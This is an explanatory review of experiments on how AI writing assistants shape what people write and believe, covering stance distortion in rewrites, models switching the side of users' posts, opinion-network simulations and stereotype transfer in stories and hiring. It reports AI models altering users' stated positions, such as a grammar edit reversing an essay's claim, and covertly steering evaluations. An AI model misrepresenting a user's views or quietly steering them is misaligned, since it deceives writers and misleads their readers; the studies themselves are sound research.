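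The important difference is that the survey participants were deceived. They had false evidence of what they had answered minutes earlier, and no reason to suspect that anyone had altered it. Nadia knows she is using an AI tool and can usually compare the rewrite with her draft. If she prefers the new version, she may have changed her mind.

Inline suggestions are even less like the trick, because they don't replace an answer the writer has already given. Writers also tend to find the suggested sentences acceptable, whereas the survey participants were shown the opposite side of an issue. And an assistant supplies arguments, while the survey participants had to find their own. Choice blindness therefore shows that believing they hold a view can help lead people to hold it, but not how often an AI tool creates that belief.

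The assistants in the 2023 social media experiment also shifted the opinions people remembered starting with, which hints that writing with AI can change people's memory of their earlier views without deception. But people may have changed their minds first, and their memories may have shifted as a result.

### Does losing track of the source change opinions?

Biased suggestions could plausibly change writers' attitudes by leading them to mistake the AI's ideas for their own, but no experiment with an AI writing assistant has tested this. Researchers would need to measure attitudes and source memory in the same people, and also vary how well those people remember the source to see whether their attitudes change as a result.

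The attitude shifts appeared in surveys straight after writing, when people could probably still remember much of what the assistant had suggested. This is one reason to doubt that the shifts began with people forgetting which ideas were the assistant's. Perfect and Stark report that the tendency to claim improved ideas as one's own grows over time, so forgetting the source might do more to preserve a shift than to start one.

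Forgetting the source of an idea also matters only if remembering it would have made the writer more sceptical. If Nadia distrusts the assistant, she may discount its argument about cycling until she forgets where it came from. But most participants in the opinion experiments thought the suggestions were balanced, so they would have had little reason to discount them even if they had remembered the source.

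Researchers could test this by having everyone write with the same biased assistant and inviting them back a week later. Just before the second attitude survey, a random half would see which ideas in their essay had first appeared in a suggestion, while the other half would just reread their essay. If the informed half moved back towards their original views more than the other half did, forgetting the source must have been helping to keep their new views in place.

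## What happens when the AI rewrites a person's opinion?

When a language model writes up a person's opinion, readers usually find the opinion firmer and the person more capable than they do from the person's own text. Most writers approve the new version, usually without editing it. In other settings, the new version takes no side or switches sides. The main studies of rewriting measured the texts and readers' impressions, but not whether the writers' own attitudes had changed.

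Stance distortion is the gap between the position readers see in a writer's own text and the position they see in the AI-assisted version. Readers might place each letter on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is full support for closing the street. If they place Nadia's own letter at 60 and the rewritten letter at 70, the distortion is 10 points. Measuring it requires both versions from the same person.

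### Two versions of the same opinion

For their main study, Röttger and colleagues recruited 1,501 UK adults who matched the census on age, gender and race. Each responded to three political propositions, drawn at random from a pool of 100 that balanced left and right. Everyone first wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. They then edited a version that Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek had produced from their agreement rating, bullet points or full paragraph.

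Writers changed only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of their edits were tiny. When asked which version they would use to explain their opinion to someone, writers chose the AI's in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written their own paragraph, so saving effort can't explain the choice. In about half of the cases where they preferred the AI's version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own.

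Next, 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing AI was involved. The main comparison excluded AI paragraphs that writers had liked less than their own, since people would be unlikely to send those. On scales from 0 to 100, AI-assisted writers seemed more extreme in their politics (+4.5), more confident (+7.8), more optimistic (+9.6) and slightly less open to changing their minds (−0.8). Their paragraphs seemed clearer (+9.5) and much more informative (+23.4).

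Readers were also more likely to place a writer in a higher education or income bracket when the text was written with AI. The odds were 5.3 times as high for education and 4.4 times as high for income. If a reader would give the writer of an unassisted text a 40% chance of having a degree, an odds ratio of 5.3 raises that to about 78%.

Distortion depended on what the model was given. Readers' impressions changed by an average of 10.5 points across 20 scales when the model got only the agreement rating, and by 10.2 when it got the bullet points. They changed by 6.0 points when the model improved a full paragraph and by 4.8 when it rewrote one. The bullet points contained the writer's reasons but barely reduced the distortion. A full paragraph also contains the writer's hedges, tone and emphasis, which may keep the new version closer to the original.

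### Distortion or a better likeness?

People's own paragraphs don't always represent their opinions better than the AI's rewrites do, so these changes aren't necessarily distortions. Someone who finds writing difficult may have a firm, well-informed opinion that their own text fails to get across.

Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers had said about themselves. They found that AI assistance made these impressions less accurate on average, though it may have made them more accurate for some writers.

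Writers also disliked some of these changes in principle. When asked whether they would be okay with AI making their political position seem more extreme, they answered 35 out of 100 on average, compared with 81 for making their writing clearer. Yet they approved the more extreme text, just as often with a warning about it as without one.

One possible reason is that 4.5 points is an average over thousands of paragraphs, and a writer looking at a single paragraph is unlikely to notice a change of that size. Another is that readers who found a writer more extreme also tended to find the writer more confident and clearer, so a writer who picks the clearer version may also be picking the more extreme one.

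AI assistance also made writers seem more alike. Writers whose own paragraphs seemed least confident gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who already seemed very confident gained fewer than 3. Chance could explain part of this difference, because a paragraph can score low when its readers are unusually harsh, and a second version would then score higher even without AI. But on 22 of the 29 measures, ratings of AI-assisted paragraphs were also closer together than ratings of the writers' own paragraphs.

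### Trust and persuasion

Two later experiments tested whether these impressions affect what readers do and think. In the first, 802 people played a trust game. For each of four paragraphs, a reader received 20p and could give any part of it to the author. The researchers told readers that the author would get three times what they gave and could send some back, so giving more meant more trust. On average, readers gave 1.56p more to AI-assisted authors than to authors who had written alone.

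In the second experiment, 7,996 people rated their agreement with a proposition from 0 to 100 before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.4 points further towards the author's side than the same authors' own paragraphs did.

Both experiments compared pairs of paragraphs in which AI had changed readers' impressions a lot with pairs in which it had changed them little:

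| Advantage of AI-assisted text | Little distortion | Large distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Extra money given to the author | 0.58p | 2.49p |
| Extra shift towards the author's side | None detectable | 2.9 points |

This comparison does not establish that distortion causes the extra trust and persuasion, because the researchers picked the pairs from existing paragraphs and did not assign the amount of distortion at random. AI changed impressions most where the person's own writing was weak, so the high-distortion pairs probably contain more poor human paragraphs, which almost any competent rewrite would beat.

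"Distortion" here also covers all 20 scales, and ratings of how informative the text seemed changed far more than ratings of how extreme the author seemed. Readers may have changed their views because the AI version gave them more reasons. Still, the experiments show that people respond differently to the two versions, so Nadia's rewritten letter could win more support for closing the street than her own version would have, even if she only half wanted it closed.

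### Essays that take no side

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found what looks like the opposite effect. They asked 100 native English speakers in the US to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write alone and gave the other 55 a chatbot based on GPT-4o mini, which they could use however they liked.

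Twelve people refused to let the AI write anything, 16 used it mainly for information or advice, and the remaining 27 had it generate much of their essay. GPT-4o then classified each essay as answering yes, answering no or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the 27 heavy users than among those who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in 100 unassisted essays were neutral, about 51 in 100 of the heavy users' essays would be.

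Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so this comparison has the same problem as the one involving people who refused every autocomplete suggestion. Those with no strong feelings about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the chatbot write the essay. Comparing all 55 people who had the chatbot with all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, but it would dilute any effect of heavy use. The estimate is also imprecise because there were only 27 heavy users.

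The questionnaires asked about writing habits, satisfaction and attitudes to AI, but didn't ask participants to rate their own views on money and happiness. So it isn't clear how many of the people who wrote neutral essays actually had no opinion. Heavy users found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote alone did, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays.

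### When a grammar check changes the argument

Asking an AI only for corrections should be safer, and Abdulhai and colleagues tested this with 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave three language models the original drafts and the same comments, then compared the models' revisions with the students'.

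The researchers measured changes with embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The students' revisions were small and went in many directions, while the models' were larger and mostly went in the same direction. In the examples the researchers describe, the models' revisions made the text more favourable to self-driving cars.

In one example, a student writing about self-driving cars said that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready. A version of Claude, told to revise for grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", dropped "perhaps", and added that America should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The revision changed the student's doubt that the cars were worth it into the view that they were worth it but should come later.

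This example shows that a grammar edit can reverse a claim, but the average effect is smaller than it suggests. The models doing grammar edits had also received the experts' comments, which covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, and so could have prompted changes to the content. When the researchers left the comments out, the average shift fell by about two-thirds, from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on one of their two embedding measures. Another condition, despite being called "minimal edits", told the models to rewrite the essay at a similar length, so its large shifts are weak evidence about the effect of light corrections.

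Embeddings also respond to style, so a more formal version of an essay can have a different embedding even if it argues the same thing. Asking an AI only to correct grammar usually changes little, but a word it changes can be the one that expresses the writer's opinion.

### Why the results point in two directions

The simplest explanation is that the models got different requests. Röttger and colleagues told the model what the writer thought and asked for a paragraph expressing it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave participants a question, which they could ask the chatbot to answer for them. Suppose Nadia types "Should towns close streets to cars?" A chatbot will probably list points on both sides. If she types "I lean towards closing my street, write my letter", it will probably argue for closure more strongly than she feels.

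In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) tested how well models preserve positions of different strengths. They gave a model one of 112 debate propositions and one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and asked for a short argument. A second run of the same model, which wasn't shown the instruction, then read the argument and picked the position the argument expressed. They repeated this 100 times for every combination.

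| Position given to GPT-5.4 | How often the second run recovered it |
|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% |
| Agree | 14.7% |
| Neutral | 70.3% |
| Disagree | 13.6% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% |

The AI's rewrites almost always preserved strong positions and usually preserved neutral ones, but they changed most moderate positions, often into strong ones. This fits both sets of findings, that a writer with a mild opinion tends to get a firm text and that a writer who states no opinion can get a neutral one.

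This may happen because the arguments for a mild position are largely the same as those for a strong one, and a short text that argues only one side reads as strong support. Human writers probably have the same problem to some extent. The reader in this experiment was also a language model, which may have picked the extreme options too readily. A small comparison with human readers, on a single proposition, suggested that both the AI's writing and the AI's reading contributed.

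The two studies also measured different things. Röttger and colleagues asked how extreme a writer seemed, while Abdulhai and colleagues counted essays that took no side. Both measures can rise at once if some mild essays become neutral and the rest become emphatic. The topics differed too. Political propositions invite people to take sides, whereas "it depends" is a reasonable answer to whether money brings happiness.

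A rewrite can take some of the feeling out of an argument without making its position neutral, and it can even make the argument stronger. In *CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025), language models were asked to improve argumentative texts. They made the English texts less positive in tone, but the texts' ratings for persuasiveness and coherence went up overall. Those ratings also came from language models.

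### Posts that switch sides

The changes described so far mostly affect how firmly a text takes the writer's side. A model can also pull everyone's text towards the same side, whatever they wrote. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (July 2026) announced research on this by the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam. The resulting paper, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), measures what models do to texts and separately simulates what might follow.

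The researchers gave nine language models old Twitter posts to improve and single-sentence arguments to turn into posts, on 13 contested topics in all. They told the models to keep the user's voice and meaning. Software then scored the stance of each text before and after the model rewrote it, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), by comparing it with texts that people had already labelled.

The models mostly shifted texts in similar directions, towards feminism, gun control and legal marijuana, and away from atheism and the death penalty. The main analysis counted only posts that stayed on their original side, because users would be unlikely to publish a post that contradicted their opinion. The researchers reported separately how often posts switched sides. The table gives these rates for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, and GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the test.

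| Topic | Gemma: against to in favour | Gemma: in favour to against | Luna: against to in favour | Luna: in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

Luna switched a post's stance much less often than Gemma on most of these topics, and its few switches on atheism were mostly in the opposite direction. But it still rewrote nearly one in five anti-feminist posts to favour feminism.

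Some of the switches happen because the model misses sarcasm. One post mocked alarm about melting ice and ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A model from the Ministral family treated the alarm as sincere and replaced the hashtag with a call for climate action. The person who wrote the post would surely notice that change, but smaller shifts are easier to miss.

The scoring software got about 87% of the Twitter posts right overall and 82% of those about feminism. Its score measures its confidence about which side a text takes, so a clearer rewrite can score higher even if the position hasn't changed. But clearer writing alone should push scores on both sides towards the extremes, and the researchers found a shift in one direction in balanced samples. When they added a conservative outlook to the instructions, the shift in favour of abortion shrank and even reversed, which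 suggests that the scores do reflect changes of position.

No writer approved these posts and no reader rated them. LinkedIn offered a similar feature for more than two years before discontinuing it in 2026.

A platform's instructions can also introduce a bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the "Explain this post" feature on X, which has the Grok model add context to a post without rewriting it, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's statements supported the post's side 35% of the time for pro-choice posts and more than half the time for pro-life posts. When the researchers removed one line of the instructions, a guideline about challenging mainstream narratives, they could no longer detect the difference.

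### Simulating a whole network

The second part of the paper asks what would happen to public opinion if many people used such a tool. Here the researchers did not measure anyone's opinion. They used a standard model from mathematical sociology in which each person repeatedly averages their starting opinion with what they see from the people they follow:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion seen in others' posts

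The number λ stands for stubbornness. A person with a λ of 1 would never change, and a person with a λ near 0 would follow the others almost completely. The AI enters through the posts, because people see the edited versions and not the authors' real opinions. In the simplest version, each edit pulls an opinion towards a fixed point ν:

opinion seen = m × real opinion + (1 − m) × ν

If m is 0.8, ν is 0.75 and the average starting opinion is 0.5, one round of editing moves the average post by 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. But readers adopt part of that shift and write their next posts from their new opinions, and the AI then shifts those posts too. The researchers compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who is connected to everyone and never changes their mind.

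If everyone is equally stubborn and influence in the network is balanced, the final shift in average opinion equals the first shift multiplied by

(1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

With λ at 0.3 and m at 0.8, the factor is 0.7 ÷ 0.44, or about 1.6, so the initial bias of 0.05 grows to about 0.08. If people are very stubborn, the factor falls below 1 and the network weakens the bias.

The researchers then ran simulations using the shifts they had measured in Gemma's edits and the real connections between about 81,000 Twitter accounts. They made up the accounts' opinions and stubbornness. When 60% of users had the AI edit everything they posted about abortion, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the initial bias, the highest ratio in any setting they tried. A ratio like this can be large because the initial bias is small.

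The simulation can't show that AI editing changes public opinion, because it assumes that people move towards what they read. Under that assumption, biased posts are bound to move the average, and the simulation only calculates how far. It also assumes that people using AI publish every edit without checking it, and it leaves out news, events and arguments with friends. The University of Oxford said in its announcement that AI tools "can subtly steer public opinion", which is accurate only as a claim about what could happen.

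### How the change could return to the writer

Neither Abdulhai and colleagues nor Tsirtsis and colleagues measured writers' attitudes after the AI changed their text. Röttger and colleagues recorded writers' positions before the AI wrote anything, but do not report measuring them again after it edited the text. The evidence that biased assistance changes attitudes comes from studies of inline suggestions and may not apply to rewriting.

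Approving an AI's rewrite could itself change a person's opinion. If people infer their opinions partly from what they have said, a writer who approves a confident paragraph may come to feel more confident, much as people who accepted altered survey answers later moved towards them. Writers also seem willing to accept AI-influenced text as their own. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited AI drafts to sound more like themselves. The edited drafts were still closer in style to AI text than to the participants' own writing, but participants felt that both represented their personal style equally well. That study concerned style, however, and people who accept changes to their phrasing may still reject changes to their political views.

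Writers in the main study by Röttger and colleagues had also just written their opinion in their own words, which may have anchored them to it. Someone who gives the model only a number has no such text to go back to.

Other people's reactions could also affect Nadia's opinion. If her neighbours read her letter as the work of a committed campaigner, they may thank her, argue with her or ask her to speak at a meeting. Each response gives her a reason to defend closure, and taking back a position in public is awkward. Nobody has tested this with AI-assisted writing.

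The third route is through what Nadia reads, which includes letters and posts that AI has rewritten for other people. The persuasion experiment found that such texts persuade readers somewhat more than the writers' own words do. The network simulation includes only this route. In it, the AI changes what a person's followers see and affects that person only through what others post. The effect would be larger if writers also moved towards the views in their own edited posts.

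These routes would move people in different directions. Inline suggestions from an opinionated assistant pull everyone towards one side. If AI rewrites made each person sound more extreme and writers came to believe them, supporters and opponents would move further apart, and the average opinion might not change. An experiment that compared only averages would then miss the shift. To detect it, researchers would have to ask the same people for their position before the rewrite and again some weeks later, and check whether they had moved away from the middle of the scale.

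## Does the transfer reach judgements about people and cultures?

Biased suggestions change how people write about others and their own culture. In one hiring experiment, they also changed some of people's judgements of a job candidate straight after writing. Nobody has tested whether such changes last, or whether a changed judgement of one person extends to the whole group that person belongs to.

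The attitude experiments dealt with public issues, where people expect to meet arguments. A stereotype is a general belief about what members of a group are like, and people often apply one without noticing. A suggestion that fits a stereotype is therefore unlikely to stand out, but people may reject one that contradicts it because it seems odd.

### Stories about doctors and presidents

Baumler and Daumé gave 414 people the openings of seven short stories to finish on a phone. One opening was "I went to the doctor yesterday. The doctor said that". The keyboard suggested words to 340 of the people, and the researchers randomly chose for each story whether the suggestions would fit a gender stereotype or go against it. The other 74 people wrote without suggestions. A language model then labelled the characters' gender, and its labels mostly matched those that ten graduate students gave to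 a sample.

The table gives the number of characters who fitted the stereotype for each one who went against it. In the first three rows, this is the number of men per woman. The wedding stories began with Joe or Sherry being happy to marry someone, so for those stories it is the number of opposite-sex partners per same-sex partner.

| Character | No suggestions | Suggestions that fit the stereotype | Suggestions against the stereotype |
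|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Joe's partner | 12.0 | 11.2 | 3.0 |
| Sherry's partner | 5.7 | 8.3 | 1.4 |

Suggestions that fitted the stereotype made no detectable difference, probably because people already wrote that way without help. The ratio for presidents rose from 14.7 to 34.3, but both figures work out to only three women presidents, in 74 and 176 stories respectively. Suggestions against the stereotype had a clear effect on every character except Joe's partner, though stereotypical characters still outnumbered the others in every story.

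People accepted some unexpected details more readily than others. When the keyboard suggested a threatening woman as president, they wrote about women presidents more often, but made them benevolent. The benevolence may have little to do with gender, since only 22 of 412 president stories had a threatening president of either sex.

People turn down suggestions selectively, so a keyboard that suggested male and female detectives equally often would not produce balanced stories. Baumler and Daumé estimate that only about 25.5% of the detectives in the finished stories would be women. This figure is approximate because they got it by drawing a straight line between the two extremes they had tested.

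The experiment can't show whether the suggestions changed anyone's beliefs. Participants answered questions about gender at the end, but the researchers used the answers to estimate the views people already held before the experiment. Most people who received suggestions had also seen both kinds, so it would be hard to trace a change in belief to either. Making a fictional doctor a woman also doesn't show what a participant believes about real doctors.

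### Biryani with "rich flavors"

The keyboard was deliberately biased, but *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) studied a bias that nobody had asked for. The participants were 60 people in India and 58 in the US, all of whom had lived in one country their whole lives. Each person wrote four short texts in English: three about a favourite food, celebrity, and festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

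A random 65 of the participants had an autocomplete based on GPT-4o. Its instructions didn't mention any culture, but the first food it suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. It adapted once people had typed enough to show that their subject was Indian.

The researchers turned each text into an embedding and compared Indian and American texts on the same topic. Average similarity rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it (d = 0.44). Texts from the same country also became more alike, so part of this increase is due to writing styles becoming less varied overall.

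Agarwal and colleagues compared assisted texts from one country with unassisted texts from the other to find out which group's writing had moved towards the other's. The autocomplete moved Indian texts towards unassisted American writing (d = 0.22) more than it moved American texts towards unassisted Indian writing (d = 0.12). The difference is small, so it is weak support for a claim about direction. The tests also treated every pair of texts as a separate observation, which produced thousands of data points from 118 people and makes the results look more certain than they are.

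The researchers also trained a simple program to guess whether a text's writer was Indian or American. It was right 90.6% of the time for unassisted texts and 83.5% for assisted ones. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time, since 36 of the 65 assisted writers were Indian. The emails were requests for leave, which rarely mention food or festivals, so the autocomplete must have changed subtler features of the writing too. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain this, because errors fell by a similar amount in both countries.

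The texts illustrate what disappeared. One participant who wrote alone described Malabar-style biryani made with nutmeg and served with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. Another, who used the autocomplete, praised biryani's "rich flavors and spices". Texts about Diwali written without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those written with AI had more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The researchers picked these examples, so they don't show how common the pattern was.

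People's choice of subject changed much less than their style. Three of 24 unassisted Indian participants wrote about Christmas, compared with five of 36 who had the autocomplete. Sushi was the favourite food in three texts by assisted Indian participants and in none by unassisted ones. The groups are too small to tell whether the suggestions caused these differences.

All participants filled in a questionnaire about their values after writing, but Agarwal and colleagues used it to confirm that values differed between the two countries, not to test whether the autocomplete had changed them. A person can describe Diwali in terms that would suit any holiday and still think of it as a religious festival.

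### Two candidates with matching résumés

In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) asked participants for decisions as well as text. They showed 672 people in the US the résumés of two recent graduates, Jennifer and John, who were applying for a financial analyst job. The two had the same grades and equivalent experience. The researchers then took the résumés away and asked participants to write an evaluation of about 150 words on each candidate.

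Participants had to press Tab at least eight times to see short phrases from GPT-4o, but could ignore what they saw. The suggestions for John were always neutral. For Jennifer, one group got phrases about competence, such as "confident in financial analysis", another got phrases about warmth, such as "diplomatic in discussions", and a third got neutral ones. No group wrote without an assistant.

People accepted 73% of the suggestions about Jennifer, perhaps because they had asked to see them. In the evaluations of her, 39% of the words came from the model. The competence phrases raised the share of competence-related words by three percentage points compared with the neutral phrases, or about five extra words in an evaluation of average length.

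After writing, participants rated the candidates' traits, chose one candidate to hire and recommended a salary for each. They also picked the one they would trust to lead a difficult project and the one they would enjoy working with.

| Suggestions about Jennifer | Chose to hire Jennifer | Would rather work with Jennifer | Average salary for Jennifer | Amount below John's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 44% | 126 people | $64,446 | $356 |
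| Neutral | 41% | 149 people | $64,132 | $984 |
| Warmth | 39% | 158 people | $64,174 | $671 |

Hiring choices differed between the groups by no more than chance would produce, and most people in every group chose John. In the competence group, 98 people trusted Jennifer more as a leader, compared with 75 in the warmth group, but there was no reliable difference from the neutral group.

Liu and colleagues found a detectable salary gap in the neutral and warmth groups but not in the competence group. They conclude that the competence phrases eliminated the gap, and the University of Chicago repeated this in its account of the study. But the researchers tested each group separately, which doesn't establish that the gap differed between groups.

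The gap was $628 smaller in the competence group than in the neutral group. A rough calculation from the published numbers puts the standard error of that difference (the typical size of a chance error) at about $450. If the suggestions had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in six. The competence phrases may have narrowed the gap, but a larger experiment would be needed to confirm it.

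The clearest effect on people's judgement was that participants who saw competence phrases rated Jennifer as less warm and less friendly than the neutral group did, and fewer of them wanted to work with her. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be a backlash, in which people dislike a woman for seeming assertive. A simpler explanation is that some participants may have thought Jennifer less likeable because of the criticisms in their own evaluations. The assistant matched its phrases to the tone of the sentence, so when a participant began to criticize Jennifer, it offered criticisms such as "less approachable in group settings" and "less attuned to others' needs".

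The researchers also displayed both texts, including that evaluation, as notes while participants rated the candidates' traits. This is realistic, since interviewers often consult notes before deciding. But the ratings may partly reflect what was on the page, and they don't show how participants would have judged Jennifer once the notes were gone. The result also concerns only Jennifer, and someone can come to see one woman as an exception without changing their view of women in general.

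### Who chooses the direction?

The hiring experiment shows that suggestions can counter a stereotype as well as reinforce it, at least in what people write and in some impressions they form right afterwards. Someone has to decide which of these an assistant should do, and whether to tell its users. Most participants didn't realize that the suggestions were meant to change how they described a woman, and they had no way of knowing that the assistant was treating the two candidates differently.

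Liu and colleagues compare their assistant to a nudge, a change in people's surroundings, such as making double-sided printing the default, that steers them without taking away any options. They admit the comparison is imperfect, because the assistant also determines which phrases people see. They suggest showing neutral phrases alongside the others. They would use such a tool openly in bias training, or offer it to hiring managers who agree to receive suggestions designed to counter stereotypes. They accept that telling people about the tool's purpose could make it less effective.

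A manager's consent to biased assistance doesn't make it fair to the candidates. John is competing with Jennifer while an assistant improves her evaluation, and she may get a better offer from colleagues who like her less. An employer could use the same method to favour any candidate for any reason, and the manager's opinion would still look independent in the file.

An assistant may favour one side even when nobody has adjusted it. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) tested language models on salary advice for men and women with identical qualifications. When the request stated the candidate's gender, the models recommended on average $2,408 more for men. The tests did not measure how the advice affects people who read it.

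It can also be unclear what a correction should aim for. Equal treatment is an obvious standard for two matching résumés, but there is no such standard for stories. Developers might want half of all fictional detectives to be women, or the real US share, which was 26.3% in 2023. Baumler and Daumé estimate that a keyboard would have to suggest women 52.2% of the time just to reach the real share.

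### Learning a bias from an AI's answers

Other researchers leave out the writing task and show people a biased AI's answers. This makes it easier to tell whether people's own judgement has changed, because they can answer before they see the AI's answers.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sadder and half were happier. They had trained an image-recognition program on the answers of 50 people who leaned slightly towards "sad". The program exaggerated this lean, calling 65% of the sets sad.

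A new group of 50 people, working alone, called 49.9% of the sets of faces sad. For 300 further sets, they gave an answer, saw the program's answer and then decided whether to change their own. The share they called sad in their first answers rose gradually from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the program's, so they had picked up its bias and were applying it to new faces rather than copying its answers.

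People who saw other participants' answers instead of the program's showed no such drift. When the researchers presented the program as another person, people still picked up its bias, but less strongly. Both the program's more one-sided answers and people's beliefs about AI therefore seem to have contributed to the drift.

In another task, people estimated what share of moving dots was travelling to the right. A program that overestimated the share made their estimates more biased, and an accurate program made them more accurate. The two programs had equally large effects, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Like most people who used an opinionated writing assistant, they underestimated the influence of the biased program.

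Glickman and Sharot also tested a social judgement by repeatedly asking 100 participants which of six people, who differed in race and gender, was most likely to be a financial manager. Some participants then looked at pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Afterwards, they chose a white man 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, the share hardly changed (28.4% before and 27.3% after).

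The AI's pictures were no longer on the screen when people made their second set of choices, so the change in judgement outlasted the pictures. But people had seen them only shortly before, and Glickman and Sharot write that further research must establish how long such effects last.

Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, studied first impressions of strangers. Across four experiments, 782 people saw photos of men and women and picked the traits that seemed to suit each person. Working alone, they tended to pick traits that earlier raters had linked to the person's gender. They then judged new faces with recommendations they believed came from an AI. Recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes strengthened this tendency, while recommendations that contradicted the stereotypes reversed it, so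 that people picked more "male" traits for women than for men.

Stereotypical advice seemed to have more influence. In the second experiment, participants' choices showed 46% of the bias in the stereotypical recommendations, but only 29% of the bias in the opposite ones. These figures measure the bias in people's final choices, not how far the advice moved them. Participants already leaned towards the stereotypes, so advice against stereotypes had to cancel that lean before it could show up in the figures. Still, people also agreed less often with advice against stereotypes than with stereotypical advice when the photo showed a man, though not when it showed a woman.

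When GPT-3.5 turned the recommended traits into short descriptions, advice that went against stereotypes became more persuasive, but stereotypical advice did not. People may need some explanation before they accept an unexpected claim. This could be one reason single-word suggestions didn't fully balance the stories about doctors and presidents.

Allan and colleagues kept the recommendations on the screen while participants chose. They may have changed their impression of a face or just followed the advice, and the study had no later round without advice that could have shown which.

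Experiments that took the AI away have had conflicting results. Baumler and Daumé describe a study of bids on rental homes in which explanations from a biased AI led people to treat Black hosts less fairly, but the effect disappeared when the AI stopped making suggestions. Vicente and Matute (2023) found that people who had worked with a biased AI on a simulated medical task kept making its errors without it. The difference may be that people in the medical task learned a rule for sorting images that they could keep using, while the bidders relied on the AI's suggestions.

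In all of these experiments, the AI's answers were separate from the participants' own, so nobody edited or signed the AI's words or could later mistake them for their own. The experiments show that people can pick up a bias from an AI without writing with it, so a change in judgement after AI-assisted writing need not come from the writing itself. They can't show whether expressing the bias in one's own sentences makes it stronger or longer-lasting.

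### What each study measured

| Study | Text | Judgement with the AI's output available | Judgement after it was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumler and Daumé | Yes | No | No |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with AI-assisted notes on screen | Not tested separately |
| Allan and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Glickman and Sharot | No | Yes, in the face and dot tasks | Yes, straight after the pictures |
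| Vicente and Matute | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the studies combines shared writing with the outcome in the last column. The hiring experiment could close this gap if the researchers took away the notes before asking for any ratings and, a week later, asked the same people to evaluate a different woman without an assistant.

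## How far do the experiments carry over to everyday writing tools?

Everyday writing tools probably shift opinions less than the assistants in the experiments did, because nobody has told them to take a side. Current models lean one way on many issues, but the lean depends on the model, the issue and the request. The size of the difference in effect is hard to estimate, because the main attitude experiments used strongly biased assistants, while studies of ordinary models mostly measure what the models write rather than how they affect users.

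Bhat and colleagues call their opinionated assistant an "analytic extreme", which makes its influence on writers easier to see. They argue that a milder bias works the same way, since any assistant has to offer some examples and arguments and leave out others. They may be right, but the size of the effect would still be unknown. If a tool suggests four reasons for closing Nadia's street and three against, she may accept some of each and send much the same letter as she would have written alone.

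Ordinary autocomplete also tends to continue in the direction of the writer's own view, which is why the social media experiment needed a second hidden instruction to keep the model's suggestions in line with its assigned view. A model's own bias should therefore matter most in the opening sentences and for people who haven't made up their minds. Bhat and colleagues add that most autocomplete products claim to avoid openly political content.

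### What models write when nobody gives them a side

Many tests of political bias use questionnaires, but people who want help with writing ask for essays, emails and posts. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) therefore built *IssueBench* from 3,916 writing requests, such as "write a blog about", and 212 political issues, both taken from real conversations with chatbots. They gave eight models a large sample of the combinations, worded neutrally. If at least half of a model's texts on an issue took the same position, they counted that position as the model's default stance. Every model had a default stance on at least 70% of the issues.

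GPT-4o mini had a default stance on 180 issues, but that makes it sound more one-sided than it was, because on 69 of them its stance was neutral. The other 111 include issues such as domestic violence, on which almost everyone would want a model to take a side. On a subset of 20 issues, all the models were closer to the opinions of US Democratic voters than to those of Republican voters. These models date from 2024, and companies have since replaced them.

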